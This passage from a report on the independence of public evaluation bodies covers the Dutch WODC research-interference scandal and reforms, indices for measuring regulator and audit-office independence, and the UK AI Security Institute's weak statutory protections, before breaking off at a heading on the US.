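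Now suppose the institute has only an agreement, under which the ministry "will endeavour" to supply data within four weeks. On 4 October the ministry replies that its lawyers are reviewing the privacy questions. Under the agreement, disputes go to the institute's director and the ministry's top official. They meet on 28 October and agree to look for a solution. On 19 November the ministry sends only regional averages, which cannot show whether trainees did better than similar people outside the scheme. The director can publish a notice that the data are missing, as the Portuguese council did, but no court can order the ministry to hand them over. Parliament votes on 9 December without the institute's report. In January the ministry gives three months' notice that it is ending the agreement.

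## Protecting the choice of methods and the freedom to publish

A ministry that hands over its data can still try to influence what researchers do with them. Scientific autonomy should prevent this, but officials and researchers still need to talk. In the invented example, the ministry commissions the study of its job-training scheme, knows how the scheme works and has to act on the findings. The Netherlands has detailed rules on the limits of such contact, written after a scandal at the WODC, the research centre of its justice ministry.

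### What officials may decide

Officials may help to decide what a study examines, but not how researchers examine it or what they conclude. *Policy research under pressure* takes this rule from the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity, under which researchers must be independent when they design, carry out and report a study, but need not always choose its subject or question. People who worked on WODC studies have described requests that test the rule, in that article and in *Ongemakkelijk onderzoek* ("Uncomfortable research"), the 2019 report of an official inquiry by Onderzoekscommissie WODC II.

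The rule seems to let an official leave a question out before a study starts. One WODC researcher said officials had wanted to keep certain questions out of a study because the answers might be negative and politically sensitive. In another study, an official asked the researchers, after they had started, to drop a sub-question that both sides had agreed on. The second request clearly breaks the rule, because by then the questions are part of the design. The first is harder to judge. A declaration by the Dutch academy of sciences forbids tailoring a study towards the answer the client wants, but a ministry that declines to pay for a question has not done that. The invented ministry could therefore ask only about trainees' satisfaction and stay within the rule. This gap matters because the LSE group's British survey found favourable reports much more often where government had helped to set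 the questions. Only giving evaluation bodies the right to start studies on their own initiative, and the money to pay for them, can close it.

A member of a supervisory committee, the group that follows each WODC study, remembered a request to use the previous year's figures because the year under study looked unfavourable. The choice of data is part of the method, so the rule forbids this. But an official can have a good reason to prefer older figures, for instance when the latest ones are provisional. Suppose the invented scheme's trainees were 3 percentage points more likely than similar jobseekers to have work in 2024, but 1 point less likely in 2025. If the 2025 figures are provisional, that objection would apply equally if they were good. Researchers can avoid the argument by choosing the years before they see any results, or by reporting both.

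"Methodological" comments on a draft are the most difficult case. Officials seldom bluntly demanded a different conclusion from WODC researchers, and instead suggested that they look at the report again for methodological reasons. Nobody can prove the motive behind such a comment, and it may be correct, in which case the researchers should act on it whoever made it. But even correct comments can distort a report. Suppose a draft contains five favourable and five critical findings, each with one real weakness, and officials point out only the weaknesses in the critical ones. Every correction is justified, yet the final report hedges its criticism and leaves its praise overstated. Reviewers with no stake in the policy therefore need to examine the favourable findings just as closely.

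One researcher left nothing out of a report but moved some findings to a footnote under pressure, and told the inquiry, "I've accepted my loss." Many politicians read only the summary or the minister's covering letter, so a finding in a footnote hardly reaches them, even if every sentence in the report is true. Because the code covers reporting, the researchers should decide how prominent a finding is. As a simple test, any finding that answers one of the research questions belongs in the main text and the summary.

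### The disclosures of 2017

The WODC publishes about 90 reports a year on crime, policing, the courts and migration. Its own researchers carry out roughly 30 per cent of the studies, and outside researchers do the rest under contract. On 6 December 2017 the television programme Nieuwsuur broadcast the contents of a complaint that a WODC employee had made in 2014 and, after retiring, had submitted again in 2017 without result. According to NL Times' *Dutch officials influence results of independent research*, the employee accused the ministry of insisting that a study find regulated cannabis growing unfeasible, and of demanding changes to the conclusions of a study on drug tourism.

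The justice minister, Ferd Grapperhaus, set up three committees. The first examined three of the disputed drug studies and judged them honest, careful and reliable, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2018), the lower house. The complaint could still be true, because researchers may resist pressure and produce a sound report. The same committee found that the WODC's director had been willing to reconsider the choice of a contractor after a senior policy official preferred another bidder, but a department head at the centre stopped this.

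Another committee investigated the handling of the complaint and concluded that both the director, Frans Leeuw, and the ministry's top civil servant had been careless, and Leeuw resigned, as DutchNews.nl's *Justice ministry research chief quits after report on whistleblower failings* reported. The remaining committee, under the law professor Marc Hertogh, examined the whole relationship between the centre and the ministry.

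### What the inquiry did and what it counted

Hertogh's committee opened a hotline, which produced 17 reports. To balance these, it invited 19 other people for interviews, including officials and former managers. It held 65 conversations in total, including follow-up calls, formal hearings and talks about individual studies. It also read the emails, drafts and minutes of four studies that interviewees had mentioned as possible examples of interference. The committee could learn from these files how pressure works but not how common it is, so it sent an anonymous survey to 1,888 people who had been involved in WODC research since 2015, and 673 completed it.

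| Group | Completed the survey | Met unwanted influence in the past two years | Had seen researchers alter results for policy reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| WODC staff | 51 of 96 | 29.4% | about 3% |
| Ministry officials | 84 of 192 | 11.9% | about 3% |
| Outside researchers | 178 of 445 | 23.0% | 9.0% |
| Supervisory committee members | 360 of 1,155 | 23.9% | 9.7% |

These percentages are rough. The survey defined unwanted influence as pressure so strong that a researcher changes the design or findings against their own conviction, which excludes pressure that fails. Only some respondents applied this definition. One outside researcher reported no influence "because we did not give in", then described the attempts. More WODC staff reported influence in the past two years (29.4 per cent) than reported ever having experienced it (27.5 per cent), which would be impossible if everyone had understood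 the two questions the same way.

Two other figures in *Policy research under pressure* need correcting. It reports that 60.9 per cent of WODC researchers refused to make any changes. No whole number out of 51 gives that percentage, but 14 of the 23 researchers who described a case does. The article also presents the 3 per cent as researchers who admitted altering their own results, and suggests that they were protecting their image. According to Onderzoekscommissie WODC II, however, the survey asked every group whether they had seen it happen. Three per cent of 51 people is also only one or two, so the gap between 3 and 9.7 per cent is weak evidence that researchers hid their own conduct.

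Among WODC staff, 41.2 per cent knew of colleagues who had experienced unwanted influence, compared with 1.2 per cent of the officials. Many officials probably saw nothing wrong with what they did. One told the inquiry that suggesting changes to a text was a normal part of working together.

The committee thought it plausible that undue influence had affected at least a few studies, but it found no sign that researchers had altered results on a large scale. It did not assess whether the roughly 1,640 studies from 2000 to 2017 were sound. All the signs of interference concerned politically sensitive subjects, so an average across 90 reports a year understates the risk to a report that could embarrass a minister. Hertogh chaired the committee and Gjalt de Graaf was a member, so their article does not independently confirm the inquiry.

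### Why the protocol and the supervisory committees failed

The WODC had more safeguards than most in-house research units. A 2016 protocol between its director and the ministry's top civil servant barred officials from ordering changes to wording, methods or results. But officials could exert influence without giving orders. They made suggestions, or a senior official invited a junior researcher for a personal talk. Before the scandal, only 23.5 per cent of WODC researchers and 26.3 per cent of officials knew what the protocol contained. The protocol also gave researchers nowhere to take a disagreement, so the most senior person involved tended to get their way.

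Each study also had a supervisory committee of experts, usually chaired by a professor, which often helped researchers resist pressure. In principle only one official could sit on each committee, but one official recalled a study of crime and asylum centres whose committee had six government members. Some members did not hide their purpose. One committee member remembered an official saying that the results were "not opportune" at that moment.

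The committees also saw only part of the process. They began work after officials had helped to frame the study and stopped once the report was finished, which one researcher said was when the pressure started. Officials could bypass a committee even while it was sitting, and 31.4 per cent of WODC staff had known them to comment on a study outside its meetings. One outside researcher found that papers meant only for the committee had reached people still to be interviewed, who had apparently been told what to say.

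When researchers refused a request, officials could turn to the researchers' managers. Almost one in ten WODC respondents said that a department head or the director had asked them to go along with an official's request against their own conviction. A supervisory committee can do little about this if the manager also sits on it, as the director sometimes did.

### What the ministry changed

In January 2019 Grapperhaus accepted the main recommendations. The WODC announced that it would move to a separate building and get a new director. The ministry would appoint a central knowledge coordinator to make its officials follow the rules on research, and the centre would appoint a chief science officer to protect its researchers' independence. The centre also signed up to the national code of conduct and to the national body that gives second opinions on research integrity.

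A ministerial order followed in November, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Regeling wetenschappelijke onafhankelijkheid WODC* (2019). It forbids ministers to instruct the centre on methods, the choice of contractor, or the content, results or publication of a study. Officials may comment on an ongoing study only through the supervisory committee. The ministry's departments must supply the information the centre reasonably needs, and the director publishes each report within six weeks of accepting it.

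The order has weak points. A later minister can withdraw it, it contains no rule on dismissing the director, and the minister appoints and dismisses the members of the advisory board that oversees the centre's quality. It lets the centre spend at least 10 per cent of its ministry budget on studies of its own choosing, but staff had told the inquiry that such studies already took up about 10 per cent at most. More than half of the WODC's researchers (54.9 per cent) had wanted legislation.

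Stricter conduct rules, set out in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Kader voor omgang tussen medewerkers van het Ministerie van JenV en het WODC*, divide a study into eight phases and assign responsibilities in each. The ministry explains what it wants to know, and the WODC decides on the final wording of the questions, the methods and the contractor. Normally one policy official sits on the supervisory committee, as an expert and not as the ministry's representative. Any comments on drafts go to all members, and an official who wants to consult a colleague about a draft must tell the committee or its chair beforehand.

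### Two years later

The ministry also appointed a professor of public administration, Paul 't Hart, to monitor the reforms for two years from September 2019. In an early report that the ministry sent to parliament, he said he had started without a detailed job description and had chosen to take stock every six months (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2020). His last report, *Terug Naar Gezond Verstand en het Goede Gesprek* ("Back to common sense and good conversation"), came out in September 2021 (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2021).

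'T Hart found no new cases of improper influence, and WODC staff felt supported by the rules and the new management. Of 30 staff respondents, 18 agreed that the reforms had strengthened the centre's independence and two disagreed. But in a survey of 125 people, of whom only 72 finished, one WODC employee reported unwanted influence during both the research and the publication of a study. Asked whether the new system was vulnerable to influence, nine of 28 WODC respondents answered at least "sometimes", none answered "rarely" or "never", and 19 did not know. A monitor who depends on interviews can easily miss pressure applied through hints, so the finding of no new cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

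The reforms also caused problems. Many people saw the new building as a symbolic measure that made informal contact harder, though the pandemic soon kept most of them at home anyway. Because normally only one official could join a supervisory committee, the agencies that carry out policy felt excluded, and some WODC researchers had to run a second advisory group to hear from them. The rules allowed an expert from such an agency to join in complex cases, but many people did not know this. Some departments avoided the duty to commission outside research through the WODC by paying for it with subsidies or using their own analysts, and nobody guaranteed the independence of that work.

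'T Hart advised against rewriting the rules so soon. The ministry had stopped a series of sessions in which officials and researchers discussed difficult cases. He regretted this and thought it helped explain why the two sides still disagreed so widely about what the rules meant.

### One report, from commission to release

The invented institute can learn from these failures when it evaluates the job-training scheme. In June 2027 the ministry sends its questions in writing, and the institute publishes them along with any it proposed that the ministry rejected. If the ministry refuses to ask whether trainees find work, parliament and the press can see this, and the institute can pay to study the question from its own research money. That money would be 1.2 million a year if set at 10 per cent of the institute's budget.

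In July, before it requests any employment records, the institute registers a research plan with an outside archive that stamps the date. The plan names the years (2022 to 2025), the comparison group, the main measure of success and the release date. The researchers may change the plan, but must record when and why. Dropping 2025 on request would therefore leave a public record. The Dutch framework also requires a research plan, but does not require the WODC to publish it before work starts. A registered plan is less useful for exploratory studies, where researchers often discover the right question in the first interviews.

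The draft goes to the supervisory committee on 15 November. Officials send written comments to all members, and the researchers log each one with their reply and any change they made. The institute publishes the log with the report, so readers can see whether the ministry criticised only the methods behind unfavourable findings. The log should cover only comments on content, because a strict rule can become a nuisance. At the WODC, even messages about meeting times went to the whole committee.

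The institute's director accepts the final text on 24 November, so a six-week limit would allow release as late as 5 January, nearly four weeks after parliament votes on the scheme. Officials could also delay the start of the six weeks by prolonging the discussion before the director accepts the report. The plan therefore fixes the release for 1 December. Only the institute can change that date, and it must publish its reasons. The head of the institute can still be dismissed, as the US labour statistics chief was, but by then the findings are public. Officials seem to accept deadlines. Of the 44 who answered 't Hart's question about the six-week rule, 20 judged it positively, three negatively and 15 neutrally, while six did not know.

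The institute writes its own press release, and the ministry responds in a separate one. A WODC case shows why. In March 2018, three months after the scandal broke, the ministry announced that its targeted approach to robbery, burglary and violent crime had reduced reoffending. The WODC report behind the announcement only tracked reoffending rates and did not test whether the policy had changed them. Among robbers, the share who reoffended within two years had fallen from 52.4 per cent for the 2004 group to 37.6 per cent for the 2013 group, but most of that period came before the ministry intensified its approach in 2011. The researchers did not see the headline before it was published. Someone reported the error to the ministry, but the announcement was still on its website when the inquiry finished.

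Under the 2019 order, the ministry must first show such texts to the WODC's director, so that the centre can check whether they represent the findings fairly. The director cannot veto them, so the hypothetical institute's statute should also let it publish a correction the same day.

Researchers need a way to complain at every stage. The 2014 complaint went to the people it was about, and the employee turned to a television programme as a last resort. At the hypothetical institute, a researcher can go to an integrity officer whom the director cannot dismiss, and then to an outside body that must answer within, say, six weeks. Complaints about officials need a separate route, because a research integrity code covers the researcher who gave in to pressure but not the official who applied it, who answers to the ministry. The institute's statute could send these complaints to the national ombudsman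 or a parliamentary committee.

A route for reporting pressure is useless if people are afraid to use it. One person who came forward to Hertogh's committee felt like "a traitor", and outside researchers worried about their good relations with the WODC. The invented statute therefore forbids the institute to dismiss, transfer or mark down anyone for reporting pressure in good faith. If it does any of these within two years of a report, it must prove it had another reason. Contractors need equivalent protection, because they can lose future work without being dismissed. When the institute rejects a bid from a researcher who has made a complaint, it must give written reasons, and someone outside the institute reviews those reasons.

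### Whether distance makes research irrelevant

Critics of such rules say that research loses its value when researchers keep their distance from officials. The strategy scholar Lawrence Freedman argued during the pandemic in 2020 that "getting the right questions and useful answers requires much closer engagement". Some of the Dutch evidence supports this. Fourteen of 42 officials told 't Hart that the new system regularly led to less contact, although only one of 28 WODC respondents agreed. Officials know which decisions are coming and which data exist, so a researcher who never meets them may study a question that no official needs answered.

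De Graaf and Hertogh accept in *Policy research under pressure* that research needs this closeness to officials. They argue that it belongs in the choice of topic and question, where officials' knowledge is most useful, and that officials who also influence the methods and conclusions eventually ruin the quality of the research they wanted to use. Officials and researchers can still talk, and an official can sit on the committee as an expert without having any say over the findings.

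The reply is convincing on methods, but it leaves officials with the most influence at the stage where the LSE group's survey suggests they affect the verdict most. That is a reason to publish the questions and fund researchers to pursue their own, but not to exclude officials. Distance is not the only cause of irrelevant research. Ministers often promise parliament a study to get through a debate, and one WODC employee described the result as many small studies, with many questions and little time, that were of little use to anyone. 'T Hart asked ministers and members of parliament to count to ten before agreeing to another study.

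## Checking whether the body is independent in practice

The Dutch research centre had a protocol that barred officials from ordering changes to its reports, but officials still found ways to influence them. Anyone judging an evaluation body therefore needs evidence about its daily work as well as its statute. Researchers have scored laws, surveyed the bodies and tracked events such as heads leaving after elections.

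### Scoring the law

Many scores for formal independence follow an index that the economist Alex Cukierman and colleagues published for central banks in 1992. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted it to regulators, which supervise markets such as energy and telecoms. A researcher reads an agency's statute and answers a set list of questions, such as how long the head's term lasts, whether a minister can dismiss the head over policy, and who controls the budget. Answers that indicate more independence on paper earn more points.

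The resulting score looks more exact than it is. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, object that such indices rank some answers without good reason, weight the questions arbitrarily and treat ranks as distances. They estimated from the data how well each question separates agencies with much formal independence from those with little, and dropped four questions that did not fit, including who appoints the head. Whether the head may hold another public office was among the questions that separated agencies best, with a value of 1.52, while control of the budget got only 0.16. The low value does not mean that money is unimportant, because the model gives weight to provisions that tend to occur together, and budget rules evidently vary on their own. An agency can therefore score well while a ministry controls its spending.

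The OECD's index for fiscal councils is simpler. In the version that Caldera Sánchez and colleagues use, four parts count equally: leadership, legal and financial independence, operations, and access to information with transparency. Each part averages the answers to about four questions, so each question is worth about 6 points out of 100. Having a website therefore counts as much as having multi-year funding. The leadership questions cover merit, length of term, who takes part in appointments and whether leaders are paid, but not the grounds for dismissal. The post of US labour statistics commissioner would probably have earned full marks on all four leadership questions, yet the president dismissed the commissioner on the day of a bad jobs report.

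Caldera Sánchez and colleagues also sorted the questions by "pinch points", the moments when politicians are most likely to put pressure on a council. Average scores were highest for the founding law and fell for later events. Their explanation is that a good founding law takes little effort from the council, whereas later it has to win attention for its reports and defend itself.

The World Bank published an index for audit offices in 2021. According to OECD/IDI, only 22 of the 118 countries it covered fully met its criteria on control over staffing, and in most of them the central government had to approve the audit office's budget.

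Prévost (2019), in *Measuring the formal and informal independence of National Statistical Offices*, scored the statistical offices of 35 OECD countries separately on law and practice. On the 100-point legal scale, a statute earns 15 points for mentioning independence or a near-synonym more than once, and 5 for stating the conditions for dismissing the head. The informal scale covers codes of practice, quality checks, a published release calendar, rules on who sees figures early, and what the office's advisory council actually does. Separate scales are an improvement because a strong score on one cannot hide a weak score on the other. But Prévost took the information on practice mainly from the offices' own websites, with outside reviews as a check, and an office under pressure is unlikely to report that pressure there.

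A score based on a body's legal protections can overstate its independence if ministers ignore the rules, or understate it if they respect customs that the law doesn't require. For example, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis gets its data by custom, which a question about legal powers of access would miss.

### Asking the audit offices

The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports audit offices around the world, surveys them every three years. In 2023, 166 offices answered. IDI's *Institutional Capacities* (2023) scores the answers against the eight principles of the Mexico Declaration, the offices' own standard for independence. The average score was 73 out of 100, with 86 for the legal rules on appointing and dismissing heads of audit offices and 62 for financial and administrative autonomy.

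The offices' answers about their budgets explain the lower figure. Only 20 per cent send their budget request straight to parliament, and for 74 per cent the finance ministry settles the amount first. Once parliament approves the money, 41 per cent have full control over how they use it. Budget interference, which 44 per cent reported, can mean cuts, withheld payments or late release of funds.

Of the audit offices surveyed, 66 per cent said they were fully free to publish their reports and 14 per cent had no freedom to do so. On average, offices published 69 per cent of their audit reports, down from 77 per cent in the 2020 survey.

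In 2023, 46 per cent of offices had full access to information, up slightly from 44 per cent in IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2020* (2020). One passage in OECD/IDI's study gives the 44 per cent as if it came from the 2023 survey, but a box beside it has the correct figure. Access still got worse overall, because many offices that had mostly had access in 2020 had little or none by 2023, and the score for this principle fell by three points.

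The large drop in access came earlier, between 2017 and 2020. In 2017, about 120 of 171 offices (70 per cent) reported full access, against about 78 of 178 in 2020. Scores fell on seven of the eight principles over the same period, and the 2023 survey was the third in a row to show a decline. But apart from access, most of the changes were small. Among offices that answered in both 2020 and 2023, the overall index fell by one point. That change means little when IDI's 2020 report gives the score for financial and administrative autonomy as 56 in one place and 64 in another.

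The survey also shows that legal protection does not always prevent interference. According to UN DESA's *World Public Sector Report 2025* (2025), 67 per cent of the same 166 offices said that their law prescribed their independence fully or to a greater extent. Since 44 per cent reported interference with their budgets, at least 11 per cent, or about 18 offices, must have reported interference despite having such a law.

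Surveys depend on what respondents notice and are willing to report. IDI warns that offices may not regard late payments or meddling with staff as interference if these are routine. A government that has installed a loyal head also controls who fills in the questionnaire, so the offices under the tightest government control may report the fewest problems.

Complaints have the same weakness. IDI's service for offices whose independence is under threat opened 18 cases between 2018 and 2025. Nine were in Europe, whose offices scored above the world average in 2020, and none was in the Arab region, which was one of the two lowest-scoring regions. European offices may be freer to ask for help.

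IDI's *Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026* (2025) scheduled the next global survey to launch in 2026. The first result to check is whether full access has recovered from its two low readings.

### Reputation as a shield

OECD/IDI's study, published in May 2026, examined influences on audit offices' independence that the laws leave out. Researchers conducted 91 interviews in seven countries, including Spain and Liberia, held four regional workshops, received questionnaire responses from 50 audit offices and drew on a survey of 1,700 legal experts in 80 countries. Informal factors made up 58 per cent of what the audit offices named as strengthening their independence, but only 43 per cent of what they named as interfering with it. Legal factors made up the other 57 per cent of the interference. Better laws would therefore remove many of the obstacles, though offices that do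 well tend to credit their relationships.

The study gives reputation the largest role. If lawmakers, civil society groups and donors trust an audit office, they are more likely to defend it, and politicians who attack it face worse consequences. The study also describes a recurring sequence in which politicians first damage an office's credibility and then remove its leaders, change its law or cut its budget. Damaging its credibility first helps them because few people will protest against the dismissal of an auditor they believe to be biased.

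All of this is perception data. The 58 per cent is a share of the factors that offices mentioned, not a measure of how much each factor helped, and auditors have reason to credit their own reputation. The study describes reputation and independence as reinforcing each other, so its interviews cannot show which came first.

The evidence on attacks is also incomplete because some of it comes from offices that had already asked IDI for help. Suppose that ministers publicly question the competence of 40 of 200 audit offices in a year, and that four of those 40, and no others, then lose powers or money. Every loss would have followed an attack on credibility, but nine out of ten attacks would have led to nothing more. An attack on a body's credibility is a good reason to check its budget and its head's position, but not enough to conclude that worse will follow.

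### Counting departures

Hanretty and Koop measured actual independence by what happened to agency heads. They collected data on how long 321 chief executives served at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, and combined two measures. The first is turnover, the inverse of the average time that heads stay. The second is the share of changes of government after which the agency got a new head within six months, which averaged 9 per cent.

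The researchers found few open dismissals. Most heads who displeased a government either resigned before it could remove them or were not reappointed. In Portugal, the chairman of the competition authority, Abel Mateus, lost his post this way after disputes with ministers over his actions against former state-owned utilities. In Denmark, the head of the environment agency resigned under a government that he thought wanted to deprive environmental policy of money. Counting only dismissals would leave out both cases.

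Turnover can mislead as a measure of independence. A head may stay for decades because ministers respect the agency, or because the head never annoys them. To check, Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen led agencies where no change of government had brought a new head, and the careers of the other eight did not suggest subservience. The six-month window is also arbitrary. It would exclude the best-known recent case, President Trump's dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner, because that came six months and 12 days after he took office.

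Departures of heads are also too rare to be much use in judging a single body. Chance differences average out across 87 agencies, but one institute may have only two or three heads in a decade, and each may have left for private reasons.

### Does a stronger statute make a regulator freer?

Hanretty and Koop then tested whether formal independence predicts actual independence by comparing the regulators' scores on both. They allowed for the rule of law in each country, the number of parties whose consent a decision needs, and differences between countries. Formal independence had a modest effect. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between two agencies, raised actual independence by about 0.2 points, a quarter of the typical difference in actual independence. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom,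 had by far the largest effect.

Greece's financial markets regulator scored almost 2.25 points below Germany's for independence in practice, and after the 2004 election the new government replaced its entire board. By the study's estimates, moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest adds only about 1 point to a regulator's score. To overtake the German regulator, the Greek one would need the third-highest formal independence of all 87 regulators, and Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway.

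There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the estimate. Without the adjustments, the correlation between formal and actual independence is 0.03, practically zero. The correlation could be this low because countries where politicians respect the law less tend to write stronger statutes, perhaps because they need them more. Even so, the result depends on the adjustments being right. When the researchers extended the six-month window to nine or 12 months, the effect of formal independence fell just short of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Five of their 22 questions about the law concern the head's term and dismissal, so part of the link may only show that long legal terms keep heads in office longer.

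Earlier studies disagree. Hanretty and Koop cite the political scientist Martino Maggetti, who studied ten Western European countries and found that an agency's age, its membership of European networks and the number of parties with a veto mattered for its independence in practice, but its formal independence did not. They also cite research finding that Norwegian agencies pay less attention to political signals than ministries do. None of these studies covers evaluation institutes. Regulators make rules and impose penalties, so politicians and companies have different reasons to interfere with them than with evaluation institutes.

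Still, a small effect can be worth having, because parliament can rewrite a statute in a year but cannot establish the rule of law by passing a bill. The estimate is a reason both to write good statutes and to avoid relying on them alone.

### A scorecard for the invented institute

Suppose the invented institute now has a statute with removal protection and a right of access, while the ministry still sets its budget every year. Outside reviewers score each protection from 0 to 3, once for law and once for practice. They define the scales before looking at any records.

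The score for law is 0 if no rule exists, 1 if the ministry can change the rule itself, 2 if the rule is in a statute, and 3 if a court or another outside body can enforce that statute. The score for practice is 3 if the records show no breach, 2 if they show an isolated one, 1 if breaches recur or cluster around sensitive subjects, and 0 if officials routinely ignore the protection.

| Protection | Law | Practice | What the records show |
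|---|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | 3 | 1 | The last two directors left "by agreement" within a year of a new minister's arrival, each with at least two years still to serve |
| Secure funding | 1 | 3 | The ministry has paid the full 12 million on time every year |
| Right of access | 3 | 1 | The ministry answered 19 of 20 general requests for employment records on time, but only one of six about the job-training scheme |
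| Scientific autonomy | 2 | 2 | Of 12 reports, 11 came out on the planned date and one came out two weeks late at the ministry's request |

The differences between law and practice within each row matter more than the totals, 9 for law and 7 for practice, which are close together and nearly useless. Where the law score is higher, someone is getting round the rules, and the institute should use its remedies or find out why it has not. A higher score for practice means that the institute depends on goodwill, and the next minister may have less of it.

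The row on data is the strongest warning sign. If the subject of a request did not affect whether the answer was late, late answers would be this concentrated by chance about once in 1,900 times. The reviewers should ask why the institute has not gone to court. The directors' departures look worse but are weaker evidence, because they could be coincidence. If a new minister arrives every three years, a third of all departures will fall within a year of an arrival by chance, and two in a row will do so one time in nine. The reviewers therefore need to interview both former directors in confidence, without anyone from the ministry present.

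The perfect score for funding may be the least reliable in the table. None of the 12 reports criticised a scheme that the minister cared about, so nobody knows what the ministry would do to the budget if one did. The lack of criticism could mean that the schemes work well, or that the directors had learned to avoid conflict with the ministry. Reviewers can check this by comparing the institute's verdicts with those of university researchers on the same schemes, and early drafts with the published versions.

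Some warning signs appear before any score changes. The minister may question the institute's honesty instead of a particular finding, or posts may stay vacant although there is money to fill them. Research questions in the first plan may be missing from the final one. The institute can easily record all of these.

The director should not fill in the scorecard alone, because a director may want to reassure the board or argue for more money. Reviewers should question staff and ministry officials separately, because the two groups gave very different accounts at the Dutch research centre.

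### The objection that an insulated body answers to no one

Some people would still have concerns about a body that scored high on every row. Voters cannot remove a director with a ten-year term who does poor work, as they can a minister. Protection from political control also does not remove the body's own biases. Economists with similar training may share a view of public debt without any outside instruction, and an institute that trusts only studies with a comparison group may undervalue schemes whose benefits are hard to measure. The body's errors can also do more damage when the public trusts it more.

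Audit offices have not done enough to answer this. IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023) found that only 57 per cent of them submit their own accounts to an outside audit, 46 per cent publish the auditor's opinion, and 52 per cent report every year on whether they met their objectives. IDI attributes the figures on accounts partly to institutional constraints outside the offices' control, but most of them could publish a yearly report on their own goals.

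Outside review is the most direct remedy. The international association of audit offices has a framework for assessing how well an office follows professional standards, and the offices of Costa Rica, Albania and Nigeria have published their results. But the assessment is voluntary and the head decides whether to publish it, so an office with problems can refuse to be assessed or keep the results private. The invented institute's statute could instead require a published review every five years, by reviewers whom neither the director nor the ministry selects. The interval should be fixed because a minister who could order a review after an unwelcome report could use that power to put pressure on the institute. Reviewers from the same profession may share its blind spots, so at least one of them should be a known critic of the institute's methods.

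If a body publishes its methods, outsiders can look for bias themselves. Suppose a fiscal council's deficit forecasts have been too pessimistic in nine of the last ten years. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and each year's error were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, because one long boom can produce several in the same direction, but the pattern would still justify a close look at the model. An evaluation institute can let other researchers rerun its analysis in a secure room with different assumptions. Open methods do not reveal bias in the choice of subjects, so the body also has to publish its work programme and the criteria behind it, as OECD/IDI recommend. The Australian National Audit Office publishes its programme every year.

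Parliament can question the body in public. Chile's fiscal council must appear before Congress twice a year and does so much more often. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues consider these hearings essential to its credibility, though Congress has also asked for cost estimates that the council lacked the staff and data to produce. A hostile majority could use hearings to intimidate the body, so hearings should cover published work, accounts and past errors, but not unfinished drafts.

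None of these remedies lets voters replace a director whose work is honest but whose priorities they dislike. Voters can elect a parliament that changes the institute's mandate, and members of parliament would have to defend the change in open debate.

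## How well government AI testing institutes are protected

A state institute that tests AI models mostly judges private companies, whereas a fiscal council judges the government that pays for it. Ministers can still have reasons to interfere, because they want AI companies to invest in their country and a bad test result can embarrass a government that has just welcomed a new model. The companies can also apply pressure, because they usually decide whether the institute gets access to a model at all.

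### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without an act of Parliament. The institute is part of a government department, not a separate legal body, so ministers can change its tasks without a vote. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons and no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

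A bigger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished the institute's parent department on his first day as prime minister and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. The move also brought the institute closer to the people who make AI policy. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. The OECD sensibly advises fiscal councils to stay out of policy-making, since an adviser who helped shape a policy will find it harder to report that it failed.

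The AI Security Institute's strongest point is its funding. It says it has £66 million a year with long-term commitments, more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, almost two years' worth of that budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Governments have funded the institute generously so far, but no law would stop a future government from cutting its budget.

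Access to models is much less secure, because the institute can test a model before release only if the company agrees. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the American company Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release. This reply, reproduced in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, is consistent with the Financial Times report.

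A company's own government can also block testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had barred testing bodies outside the United States from the most advanced models. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute had resumed testing, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute could not overrule Washington, but it could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give the company a commercial reason to ask Washington for permission.

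A House of Commons committee has called for legislation. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee reported that the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and that Britain lacks statutory powers to access models. The committee wants a separate regulator to have these powers and to be able to delay or prohibit a model's release. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. This would keep the institute's scientists out of disputes over enforcement, but it would not protect them from ministers unless the bill also fixed the institute's mandate, funding and right to publish. The government has not introduced such a bill. A backbencher's bill to prohibit superintelligent AI has no government support and is unlikely to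 get far, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The institute's freedom to publish has not been seriously tested. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But he was calling for an international agreement on AI at the time, and the letter supported his case. An unwelcome letter might have stayed private, because the law sets no publication dates for the institute that a prime minister would have to respect.

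### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

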